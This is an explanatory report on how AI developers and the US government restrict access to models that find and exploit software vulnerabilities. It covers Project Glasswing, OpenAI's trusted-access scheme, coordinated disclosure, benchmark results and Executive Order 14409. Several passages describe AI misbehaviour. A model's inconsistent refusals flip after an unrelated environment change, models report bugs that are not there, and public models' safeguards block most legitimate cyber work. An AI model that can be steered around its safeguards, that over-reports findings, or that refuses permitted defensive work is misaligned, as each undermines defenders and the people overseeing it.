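# Who gets early access to AI models that find software vulnerabilities, and how their findings are disclosed

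## What these models do and how restricted access began

Some AI models can read a program's code, find mistakes that would let an outsider break in, and write code that exploits them. In April 2026 two American AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, each gave such a model only to selected users who defend software. In a restricted-access programme like these, a developer gives selected organisations and people, called participants, a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot use. The aim is to give defenders a head start, which is the time between their first use of a capability and attackers' access to an equivalent one. The value of a head start depends on how much repair work defenders can finish before it ends, and repairing software involves steps that most of its users never see.

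### From discovery to installed fix

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that someone can use to make the software do what its owner forbids. An exploit is working code, or a set of steps, that uses a vulnerability in this way. Finding a flaw does not guarantee an exploit, and for some flaws every attempt to build one fails.

Public records document most of the history of one flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security that is used in firewalls, among other things. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a mistake in the part of OpenBSD that handles network connections. The mistake allowed anyone who could connect to a machine to crash it remotely. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search cost under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, which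 also produced several dozen other findings.

At that point the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists yet. Anthropic uses the term more broadly for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, while some researchers keep it for flaws that attackers were already using when the public learned of them. Anthropic told OpenBSD's maintainers, the people responsible for the project, and did not publish the details. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder first tells the software's maker privately, then publishes after a fix or a set deadline, often 90 days. Before a flaw is reported, someone has to triage it by checking whether it is real, how severe it is and whether it is already known. Anthropic said in a later update that, for open-source software, its staff or an outside security firm reproduce the problem, reassess its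 severity and look for an existing fix before writing to the maintainers.

The OpenBSD maintainers wrote a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and published it on March 25, 2026. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced the change in the project's records and found one new check among lines up to 27 years old. Anthropic publicly explained the flaw on April 7, thirteen days after the patch. In its notice, as Willison quotes it, OpenBSD called the change a "reliability fix" and did not mention an AI model, so an administrator who read it in March had little reason to install the patch quickly.

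Many flaws also receive a CVE, the public identifier in the common international catalogue. According to Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a body authorised by the CVE Program, often the vendor itself, normally reserves a number when it accepts a report. It publishes the record when it discloses the flaw, usually together with the fix and a security notice.

A patch protects users only once they install it. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, in a launch video that Willison quotes, said that after the fixes "anyone who runs the software is no longer vulnerable to these attacks", but this is true only of people who had installed them. Nobody has published a count of how many did. Mosk makes the same reservation about his own data, which cover vendors' fixes but not whether or when users applied them. Any delay in installing a fix matters because attackers also learn about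 a flaw when it is published. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure.

### How a model searches code

Anthropic's researchers put the program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet access and gave the model a short instruction to look for a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, and ran the program to test the guess, repeating these steps as often as it needed. It then either said that it had found nothing or wrote a report with steps for a human to reproduce the problem, sometimes with a working exploit. Many copies worked at once on different parts of the program, and another copy reviewed the reports and dropped the trivial ones.

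Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a participant's view. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, used Mythos Preview to search more than fifty of its own code repositories for vulnerabilities. When a test failed, the model read the failure, adjusted its guess and tried again. Cloudflare's engineers valued this loop because AI models raise many false alarms. A model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, usually hedged with "possibly" or "in theory". A working demonstration shows that the reported bug is real. Even so, Cloudflare added a second AI agent whose only job was to try to disprove the first one's findings.

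The loop works best when the model's findings can be confirmed automatically. Errors in how a program handles memory are the standard case, since they make the program crash or set off an automatic checker. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, which they chose partly because they are easy to verify. Mosk points out that no automatic test can confirm a missing permission check, because someone has to understand how the software is meant to behave. Anthropic's published examples are therefore mostly the kinds of flaw that suit the models best.

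### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

To judge whether a flaw matters, a defender has to work out what an attacker could do with it, and the most convincing proof is an exploit. Defenders and attackers do the same work up to that point. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to attack software came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy rather than from specific training, and those improvements also made the model better at patching. A developer can't easily remove the ability to attack software without also making the model worse at defensive work.

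After a vulnerability is found, the defender's job takes longer than the attacker's. The defender has to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. An attacker with a working exploit doesn't have to do any of this. When Cloudflare let the model write some patches, it found that a few fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on.

Carlini and colleagues nonetheless expect defenders to benefit more eventually. They cite the precedent of the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now also a standard defensive tool. They concede that attackers could gain in the short term if AI developers release models carelessly. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because a fuzzer only produces a crash and an expert still has to write the exploit.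 Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a serious flaw, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

In 2026, AI models improved more at writing exploits than at finding flaws, which public models could already do. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, as saying that AI-written security reports had gone from obvious rubbish to real reports about a month earlier. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's publicly available model at the time, found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same task. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call this ability to write exploits one of Anthropic's primary reasons for restricting Mythos Preview.

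### What independent tests found

Anthropic based its decision on its own tests. Cheng and colleagues write that no public benchmark of exploit-writing was hard enough for the model in April. The independent results came out after the launch, so they played no part in the decision, though they can still support it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker with a foothold in it must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms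 carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but declined to say whether it could succeed against a well-defended one.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is narrower, testing whether a model can exploit known flaws but not whether it can find new ones. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, with all of V8's normal defences on. The model receives each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The test therefore shows what an attacker could do to people who have not yet installed a published fix. Automatic checks credit the model with up to 16 capabilities per flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes.

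AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran its own version of the test. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, reports that Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of all available capabilities. The best public models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, achieved 38.1% and 40.7%. Every strong model gets the easy capabilities, so these figures understate the difference on the hard ones. In Lee and Brumley's main test, Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws and no public model reached it on any, though GPT-5.5 did on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own software. Anthropic ran the Claude models for that study and gave the researchers the transcripts to check, so CAISI's separate run is the more independent of the two.

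The lead is smaller on other tests, including ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of 898 known flaws in a wider range of software, and CTF-Archive, CAISI's collection of hacking puzzles.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", complete runs out of 10 (AISI; AISI) | 3; newer version 6 | 3 | 0 (Opus 4.6) |
| ExploitBench, % of capabilities (CAISI) | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 (Opus 4.8) |
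| ExploitGym, working exploits out of 898 (Cheng and colleagues; Mosk) | 157 | 120 | 15 (Opus 4.6) |
| CTF-Archive, % of puzzles solved (CAISI) | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 (Opus 4.8) |

GPT-5.5 actually did better on the puzzles, and by May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had equalled Mythos Preview's first result on the simulated network. Some observers concluded that Anthropic had oversold its model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, traced part of the disagreement to an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and part to benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum. Its own combined index shows a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. That seems the right reading: Mythos Preview's clear lead was in building complete exploits against well-protected software, and elsewhere it was one strong model among others.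 CAISI also ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off, so an ordinary user of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 would have got less help than the scores suggest. (Safeguards are the refusals, automatic filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful cyber work.)

The strongest models have since done much better. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most capable US models averaged 28.5 of the 32 network steps. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation the security firm Irregular did with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

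### The launches of April 2026

The public learned of Mythos in March, when Fortune reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally exposed. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capability. Shares in several security firms fell by 5% to 11% after the report, according to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026).

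Anthropic opened Project Glasswing on April 7. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Participants were to use the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software.

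Anthropic's case for restricting access was that it expected others to reach the same capability soon and wanted the most widely used software repaired first. In May, Cheng and colleagues guessed that models of this level would be widely available in six to twelve months. There are already signs that other models are catching up. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run its parameters and the company cannot withdraw access. Kimi K3 has finished AISI's simulated network once in ten attempts, though it reached only step 17 on average.

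Anthropic also said that it lacked safeguards good enough for a general release. Cloudflare's experience supports this. Participants used Mythos Preview without the extra filters of public models, and the model's own refusals were inconsistent. It refused to do some research on one project, then agreed to the same work on the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. Because its refusals were so unreliable, preventing misuse depended mostly on choosing who got access. Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but still thought the caution was warranted.

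OpenAI followed a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less often when defenders test their own systems. It limited the model to the highest tiers of Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that OpenAI says includes thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. AFP reported that OpenAI did not think it right to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred to verify users by more automated and objective means. Anthropic had picked its partners itself. It has since added about 150 organisations and, in October, opened tiers that security teams can apply for.

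The two companies disagreed from the first two weeks about who should be allowed to use such a model. How to handle the vulnerabilities it finds drew less attention at the launches. Anthropic's staff checked the OpenBSD flaw, reported it to people who could fix it and kept it private until a patch was out. A participant with the same report could instead have withheld it, published it early or passed it to a government.

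## Who should decide who gets access

When Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their models in April 2026, no American rule governed whom they admitted. Each company chose users in its own way, and others soon argued that companies should not make this choice. Some want published rules for every developer, some want the government to choose or help choose, and some want no restrictions on access. Much of the argument is about what the people choosing know about the world's important software and what they stand to gain from the choice.

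### The developer picks a few defenders

Anthropic hand-picked the defenders who would get Mythos Preview partly because it expected models to advance substantially within months, while repairing the world's software might take years. It chose organisations whose systems make up "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface". A fix in a major operating system reaches far more people than a fix in one hospital's booking software, so giving the model to a few organisations can protect users who have never heard of the programme.

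Choosing partners by hand is also fast. Many of the partners had used the model for several weeks before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. An open call for applications would hardly have allowed that. Willison, who was not a partner, called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

But a developer knows some parts of the economy much better than others. Of the eleven outside launch partners, nine were technology companies, one was a bank and one was the Linux Foundation. None of them runs a hospital or a power grid. Anthropic didn't name the forty or so other organisations it admitted, so outsiders could not tell whether they covered the missing sectors. Firms that wanted access had to ask for it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months before it widened access in June to more than 200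 companies and governments.

Anthropic says in its defence that it never meant the list to be permanent. At the launch it called Glasswing a starting point and suggested that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might be the "ideal home" for such work in the medium term. When it expanded its programme in October, it opened applications but still decided for itself who would get access.

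### The developer verifies many users

OpenAI objected to deciding centrally who may defend themselves, and proposed an alternative. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that OpenAI wants its tools to be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse", and proposes admitting people by clear, objective criteria, starting with identity checks like those that banks run on new customers. OpenAI reasoned that danger depends on who uses a model and for what, as well as on the model itself, so a developer that can establish that a user is trustworthy doesn't need to limit the model to a short list.

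When OpenAI started the scheme as a pilot in February, it gave another reason: many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be available from other providers. If attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, a developer prevents little harm by turning away a real defender.

The scheme has several levels. Individuals who pass an automated identity check get OpenAI's existing models with fewer refusals on security questions. Those who give further proof that they are defenders can ask for a higher tier. At the top tier, OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its least restricted model, only to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted, much as Anthropic had chosen a limited group. Most of the thousands of verified users would therefore get a more restricted model.

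An identity check shows who an applicant is, but not what they will do later or who else might get into the account, so OpenAI also monitors how people use the model. It warned that it might limit access for customers on zero data retention, which means it keeps no record of their requests, and for those who reach the model through another company's platform. That is awkward for a security team that doesn't want OpenAI to keep requests describing the team's own unpatched flaws. OpenAI's announcement mentioned identity checks and "trust signals" but didn't list criteria that a rejected applicant could check the decision against.

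The two companies' policies have since become more similar, and both now take applications. Organisations on Anthropic's developer platform or enterprise plan can apply for any of three tiers, and individuals such as independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for one of them. The current dispute is over who writes the criteria and whether anyone outside the companies can read them.

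### Public rules for every developer

Four Comcast employees, Vaibhav Garg, Elizabeth Chernow, Jayati Dev and Noopur Davis, want the criteria for access to be public and standardised. In a paper for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, they propose "Responsible Advanced Access" and model it on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In the early years of computer security, some researchers published flaws at once, some vendors denied the flaws existed, and users suffered. Carnegie Mellon University set up a coordination centre in the late 1980s. Similar teams followed, and over time they turned their practices into international standards. The Comcast group argues that these norms sped up security work by giving finders legal protection and vendors time to fix flaws.

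A company acting alone, they say, cannot know all the different software on which power, communications and finance depend. The firms it leaves out have to guess whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships. They also warn that a developer can release a capability faster than defenders are able to absorb it. A public framework would have to answer five questions:

- Who is eligible? The group would admit organisations whose disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology is especially likely to produce useful findings.
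- What do participants owe in return? They should handle the model securely, test in a structured way, share lessons promptly and coordinate with their peers.
- In what order do they get access? They should get it in phases, so that triage and repair can begin before the capability spreads.
- Who convenes the process? The group points to existing bodies, among them a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, the councils for each infrastructure sector, and the US standards agency, NIST.
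- Who defines the rules? The group wants written terms of use, thresholds for misuse and penalties fixed in advance, but it names no rule-maker.

The proposal's lack of a rule-maker is a serious gap. The Comcast group sees no need for heavy regulation or new licences, so a developer that ignored the framework would risk little beyond its reputation. An applicant would know the criteria but would have no recourse if a developer misapplied them, because the proposal includes no appeal.

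Time is also a difficulty, because disclosure norms took many years to settle and the head start may last only six to twelve months, by Cheng and colleagues' guess. The Comcast group replies that the authority to convene people already exists and that only a repeatable process is missing. Part of its proposal needs no convening, since a developer could publish its criteria and its reasons for refusals now. Funding the work is harder, because faster discovery means infrastructure operators must pay for repairs sooner. The group expects that governments will have to help, as they eventually did with disclosure.

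Comcast runs a large communications network and was not among Anthropic's named launch partners, so a test based on the harm from disruption would favour it. BSA, a software industry trade association, wants a different test. Its *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* also calls for a single voluntary process, transparent and aligned across countries, but would give the strongest tools first to the "most capable and impactful" defenders, a group close to Anthropic's original list. A regional electricity company might get access early under Comcast's test and late under BSA's, so people who agree that the rules should be published would still have to argue over what they contain.

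### A role for the government

In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the US government is "uniquely suited" to lead programmes that complement the companies' own. They use "differential access" for a strategy that shapes who can use cyber-capable models so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Much of their argument is that developers have limited insight into national security risks, whereas the government has classified intelligence about attackers and understands which systems its own missions and the country's infrastructure depend on.

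They also argue that access alone is not enough for defence. A utility that receives a model still needs people who can fit it into its systems, and many important defenders lack the expertise, money or willingness to experiment. Finding more flaws can even help attackers if operators can't fix them. Hospitals and utilities run continuously and cannot stop for every patch, so they often need advice on which flaws to leave unpatched and how to shield them from attack. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a defender with a lot of software to protect may do better with a cheaper one. Only the government can repair the software it builds for its own use.

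Officials' secret knowledge of threats is a reason to give them a say in who gets access, but a shortage of engineers and money is a reason for the government to supply both, which it can do without deciding who gets access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt combine elements of the two approaches. They want a federal strategy, agreements with developers that guarantee access for priority agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators, and public investment in standards and tools for automated defence.

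OpenAI has also argued for a larger government role. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, the company said in June that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety, and it called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suspected that OpenAI was motivated by business interests as well as real concern, because large, well-funded firms can handle such reviews most easily. Testing a model is different from choosing who can use it, and OpenAI's April objection to choosing defenders centrally would apply to a government office as much as to a company.

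### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency, CISA, 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so outsiders may never learn what the threshold is.

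The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get early access. The aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

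The order says the 30 days run before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", so the government gets access first and the selected defenders second. The order sets no date for public release. Published summaries disagree about which release the 30 days precede. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* says it is release to the public. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, refers to releasing the model "more broadly". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* mentions "deployment" in one place and release to partners in another.

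If a head start lasts six to twelve months, a full 30-day government window uses up between a twelfth and a sixth of it before any participant outside government gets access to the model. Government defenders can use that time, and evaluators want more of it. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien quote their colleague Theo Bearman, who points out that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short periods companies allow them. An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window, which would have suited evaluators better but delayed defenders outside government by three months.

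The order states a purpose for choosing partners but sets no criteria, and it has no rule for resolving disagreements between the developer and the government. Section 3 also denies officials any authority to create a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model, so a developer who dislikes the government's choices can presumably leave the framework. A hospital or security firm that they leave off the list can't put similar pressure on them. A standard closing clause in the order rules out any enforceable right against the government, so the order itself gives a rejected applicant no appeal.

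Leaving the framework could still hurt the developer. Levi and colleagues warn that companies outside it may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners for other models. The government also has stronger tools. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, notes that in June the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market.

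### The framework that nobody published

In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that the agencies had completed the framework by their August 1 deadline, but the administration didn't release it. Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official explained that documents can be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

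The companies that joined are harder to identify. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with a larger group, which according to Forlini also included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and various smaller companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, though a source told her that only a handful were in the room when the framework itself was discussed. But neither Nolan nor Forlini names a company that had handed over a model under the framework. The White House had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

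The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people who attended briefings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they say it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open-weight models. During the government's review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the work. Axios could not establish who the trusted partners would be, or whether a foreign government could become one.

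Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, which fits poorly with the order. If the government has a nearly finished model for up to 30 days just before launch, trusted partners will have little time to use it before everyone else. Unless the unpublished text addresses this, the framework may give the government early access but do much less for other defenders.

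People with opposing views on AI regulation dislike the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI oversight, wants a civilian agency in charge. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern that companies that missed the briefing may stay out because they know too little about what they would be joining. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

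A reasonable argument for hiding the benchmark is that a developer who knew the test could tune a model to score just below the threshold. That argument doesn't extend to the criteria for trusted partners. A water company, for example, can't game those criteria in any dangerous way, and it needs to read them before applying.

### No gate at all

Jaya Baloo, a senior executive at Aisle, which uses AI to find and fix software flaws, thinks restricting access to these models hurts the wrong people. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she first gives the argument for restrictions. The best state hackers don't need a model's help, but a capable model makes years of expertise available to many more people. Restricting access can slow that spread and make attacks harder, even if it never stops the most determined attackers.

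She answers that defenders need the same capability and start from a worse position. They are short of time, people and tools, and they need approval for purchases, which attackers seldom do. Restricting access adds another delay. Large companies can make up for it with staff, but small firms and public bodies often cannot, although they have the most to gain from a tool that substitutes for missing skills. Small teams also maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on.

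Baloo compares restricting access to these models with the limits governments put on exporting encryption in the 1990s. "The restrictions primarily delayed defenders", she says, and she fears the same result with AI. The comparison is only partly convincing, because encryption mainly protects whoever uses it, while a model that writes working exploits lets an attacker immediately target anyone who hasn't yet installed a patch. The encryption limits also lasted for years, whereas developers argue that restricting access to a model for a few months is enough to matter.

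She doesn't measure how long the access restrictions of 2026 have delayed defenders, and one of her own examples even counts against her argument. She says AI-written reports have overwhelmed open-source projects, and that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, announced a month-long break from reviewing them. Giving everyone a stronger model at once would probably bring such maintainers more reports before it brought them more help. Baloo would reply that AI is also good at easing the shortage of human capacity, and that faster fixes will matter more than additional findings.

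Baloo wants policymakers to ask whether a tool's total benefit to defence outweighs its advantage to offence, rather than whether it could help an attacker, since most security tools could. This is a better question, but the answer doesn't always favour open release, and she doesn't say that every model should be public. She advises heads of security to assume that their adversaries already have capable models and to plan for parity, which is sensible whoever controls access.

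### What the people choosing stand to gain

A developer that decides which security firms get access to its models also sells to those firms and competes with them. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among Anthropic's launch partners. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 was available in the company's own security product, Claude Security, and "coming soon" to its partners' defence tools. OpenAI also has a security product, Codex Security, which monitors code, checks suspected flaws and proposes fixes. By OpenAI's count, it had contributed to over 3,000 repairs of critical and high-severity flaws by April.

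Axios describes the result of selective access as a new centre of power. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. The Comcast group calls opaque choices about who gets access "de facto market gatekeeping", since a customer may well prefer a vendor that a developer has admitted. Selective access also lets developers earn money from a model they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. Once Anthropic's free credits run out, Glasswing participants pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they send to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produces.

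The developers have not published their criteria for access, so outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal was for security or commercial reasons. However, neither Axios nor the Comcast group names a firm that a developer shut out to protect its own product, and Anthropic's launch partners included Google, a direct competitor in AI.

An administration can also favour some companies over others. Shortly before Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* connects that dispute with a warning from Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who said that letting officials help choose partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with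 the administration. Londoño told PBS that the order was a step in the right direction, though he called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent". Business Standard reports that the NSA continued to work with Anthropic despite the Pentagon dispute.

Joint selection doesn't remove either conflict. A developer could propose its best customers, officials could reject a company that had annoyed the president, and under an unpublished framework nobody else would learn of it. Morrison Foerster's lawyers list the chance to shape the network of trusted partners as a practical advantage of taking part. Published criteria and written reasons for refusals would make both kinds of favouritism easier to spot. A rejected applicant would still need someone who wasn't involved in the choice to hear a complaint, and none of the five arrangements provides for that.

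| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can appeal | What the public can read | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked defenders (Anthropic, April 2026) | The developer | Nobody; Anthropic announced no procedure | The launch partners' names, but not those of the other 40 or so organisations | The developer overlooks sectors it doesn't know, or favours its customers |
| Verified users (OpenAI, April 2026) | The developer, partly by automated checks | Nobody; OpenAI announced no procedure | The principles and some of the methods, but not the full criteria | A verified user misuses the model, or a real defender can't prove it |
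| Responsible Advanced Access (Comcast group) | Developers, under common rules whose author is not settled | Not settled | Eligibility, the application process and participants' duties | The rules come too late, or developers ignore them |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director designates models; government and developer choose partners together | Nobody, under the order | The order, but not the threshold or the framework | Officials or developers favour allies unseen, and the review uses up the head start |
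| No gate (Baloo's argument taken to its end) | Nobody | No one needs to | The model is open to all, so there are no criteria | Attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, who need longer to act on it |

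## Choosing participants and setting their terms

Anthropic and OpenAI both take applications now, so each has had to decide what an applicant must show. Developers have admitted applicants on three grounds: the damage that an attack on the applicant could cause, proof of identity and competence, and the kind of work the applicant wants to do. Any one of these alone leaves out people a defensive programme should admit, and the current rules combine all three.

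### Damage, identity and work

When Anthropic enlarged Project Glasswing in June, it chose participants mainly by how much damage an attack on them could do. The new group of about 150 was spread across more than 15 countries, and many of its members came from sectors with little representation in the April group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

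Anthropic didn't explain how it made the estimate, and "affect" could mean anything from a slow website to a death. A regional hospital fails this test even if a break-in would badly hurt its patients. A firm that tests other companies' security also fails, because few people depend on its own code. An unpaid maintainer whose small component is used in thousands of products might pass, but only if Anthropic knows which products contain it.

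Small and unknown applicants do better when a developer asks for proof of identity and competence. The developer checks a passport or company registration, then may ask for professional certificates or a record of reported flaws. Maintainers who work under a pseudonym can't pass the identity check, and self-taught researchers who have never reported a flaw will struggle to prove their competence. A hospital can prove that it exists but may have no staff who can prove competence in security. Requiring competence also means that a participant who turns to crime can do more harm.

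A developer can instead judge the proposed work. Someone who analyses malicious programs gets permission for that and nothing more, which also makes a stolen account less useful to an attacker. But real jobs often don't fit within one permission. A researcher allowed to confirm flaws may need to write an exploit to do it. The developer also has only the applicant's description of the work at first, so it has to monitor the work afterwards. This excludes anyone who can't let the developer keep their requests.

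Even a well-chosen participant may not be ready to use the model. An engineer writing in TechRadar calls restricted access "only the vendor's admission process" and wants each organisation to run its own test before it connects a model to its code and logs. Each organisation would have to establish who can reach the model, what data leaves the organisation, whether the model can act or only analyse, how fast staff can cut it off, and which one person can order them to do so. The engineer gives no example of an admitted organisation that got this wrong, but a developer can't learn most of these details from an application form.

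### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had let vetted security teams use its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models have "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work". Anyone can still use them to review code, fix known problems and look for flaws in their own source code.

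The merged programme has three tiers. All of them include Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos among them, and the tiers differ in how much the safeguards let through. Defense Access is for protecting an organisation's systems. Red Team Access adds penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system with its owner's permission. (A red team is a group that plays the attacker in this way.) Specialized Access extends such testing to systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets. The main terms in early December, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, were these:

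| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it adds | Incident response, malware analysis, triage and validation of flaws | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
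| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Proof of competence in security testing | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of needed tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

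Defense applicants mostly prove who they are. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A testing firm needs one of a few listed credentials in its own name, such as a recent credit for a CVE, a recognised testing accreditation or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. A company's in-house red team needs proof of the company's security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate. It also needs certified testers, published work or a redacted test report, and it must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic warns that meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

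Some activities are off limits at every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) adds that Red Team users still face real-time blocks if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems.

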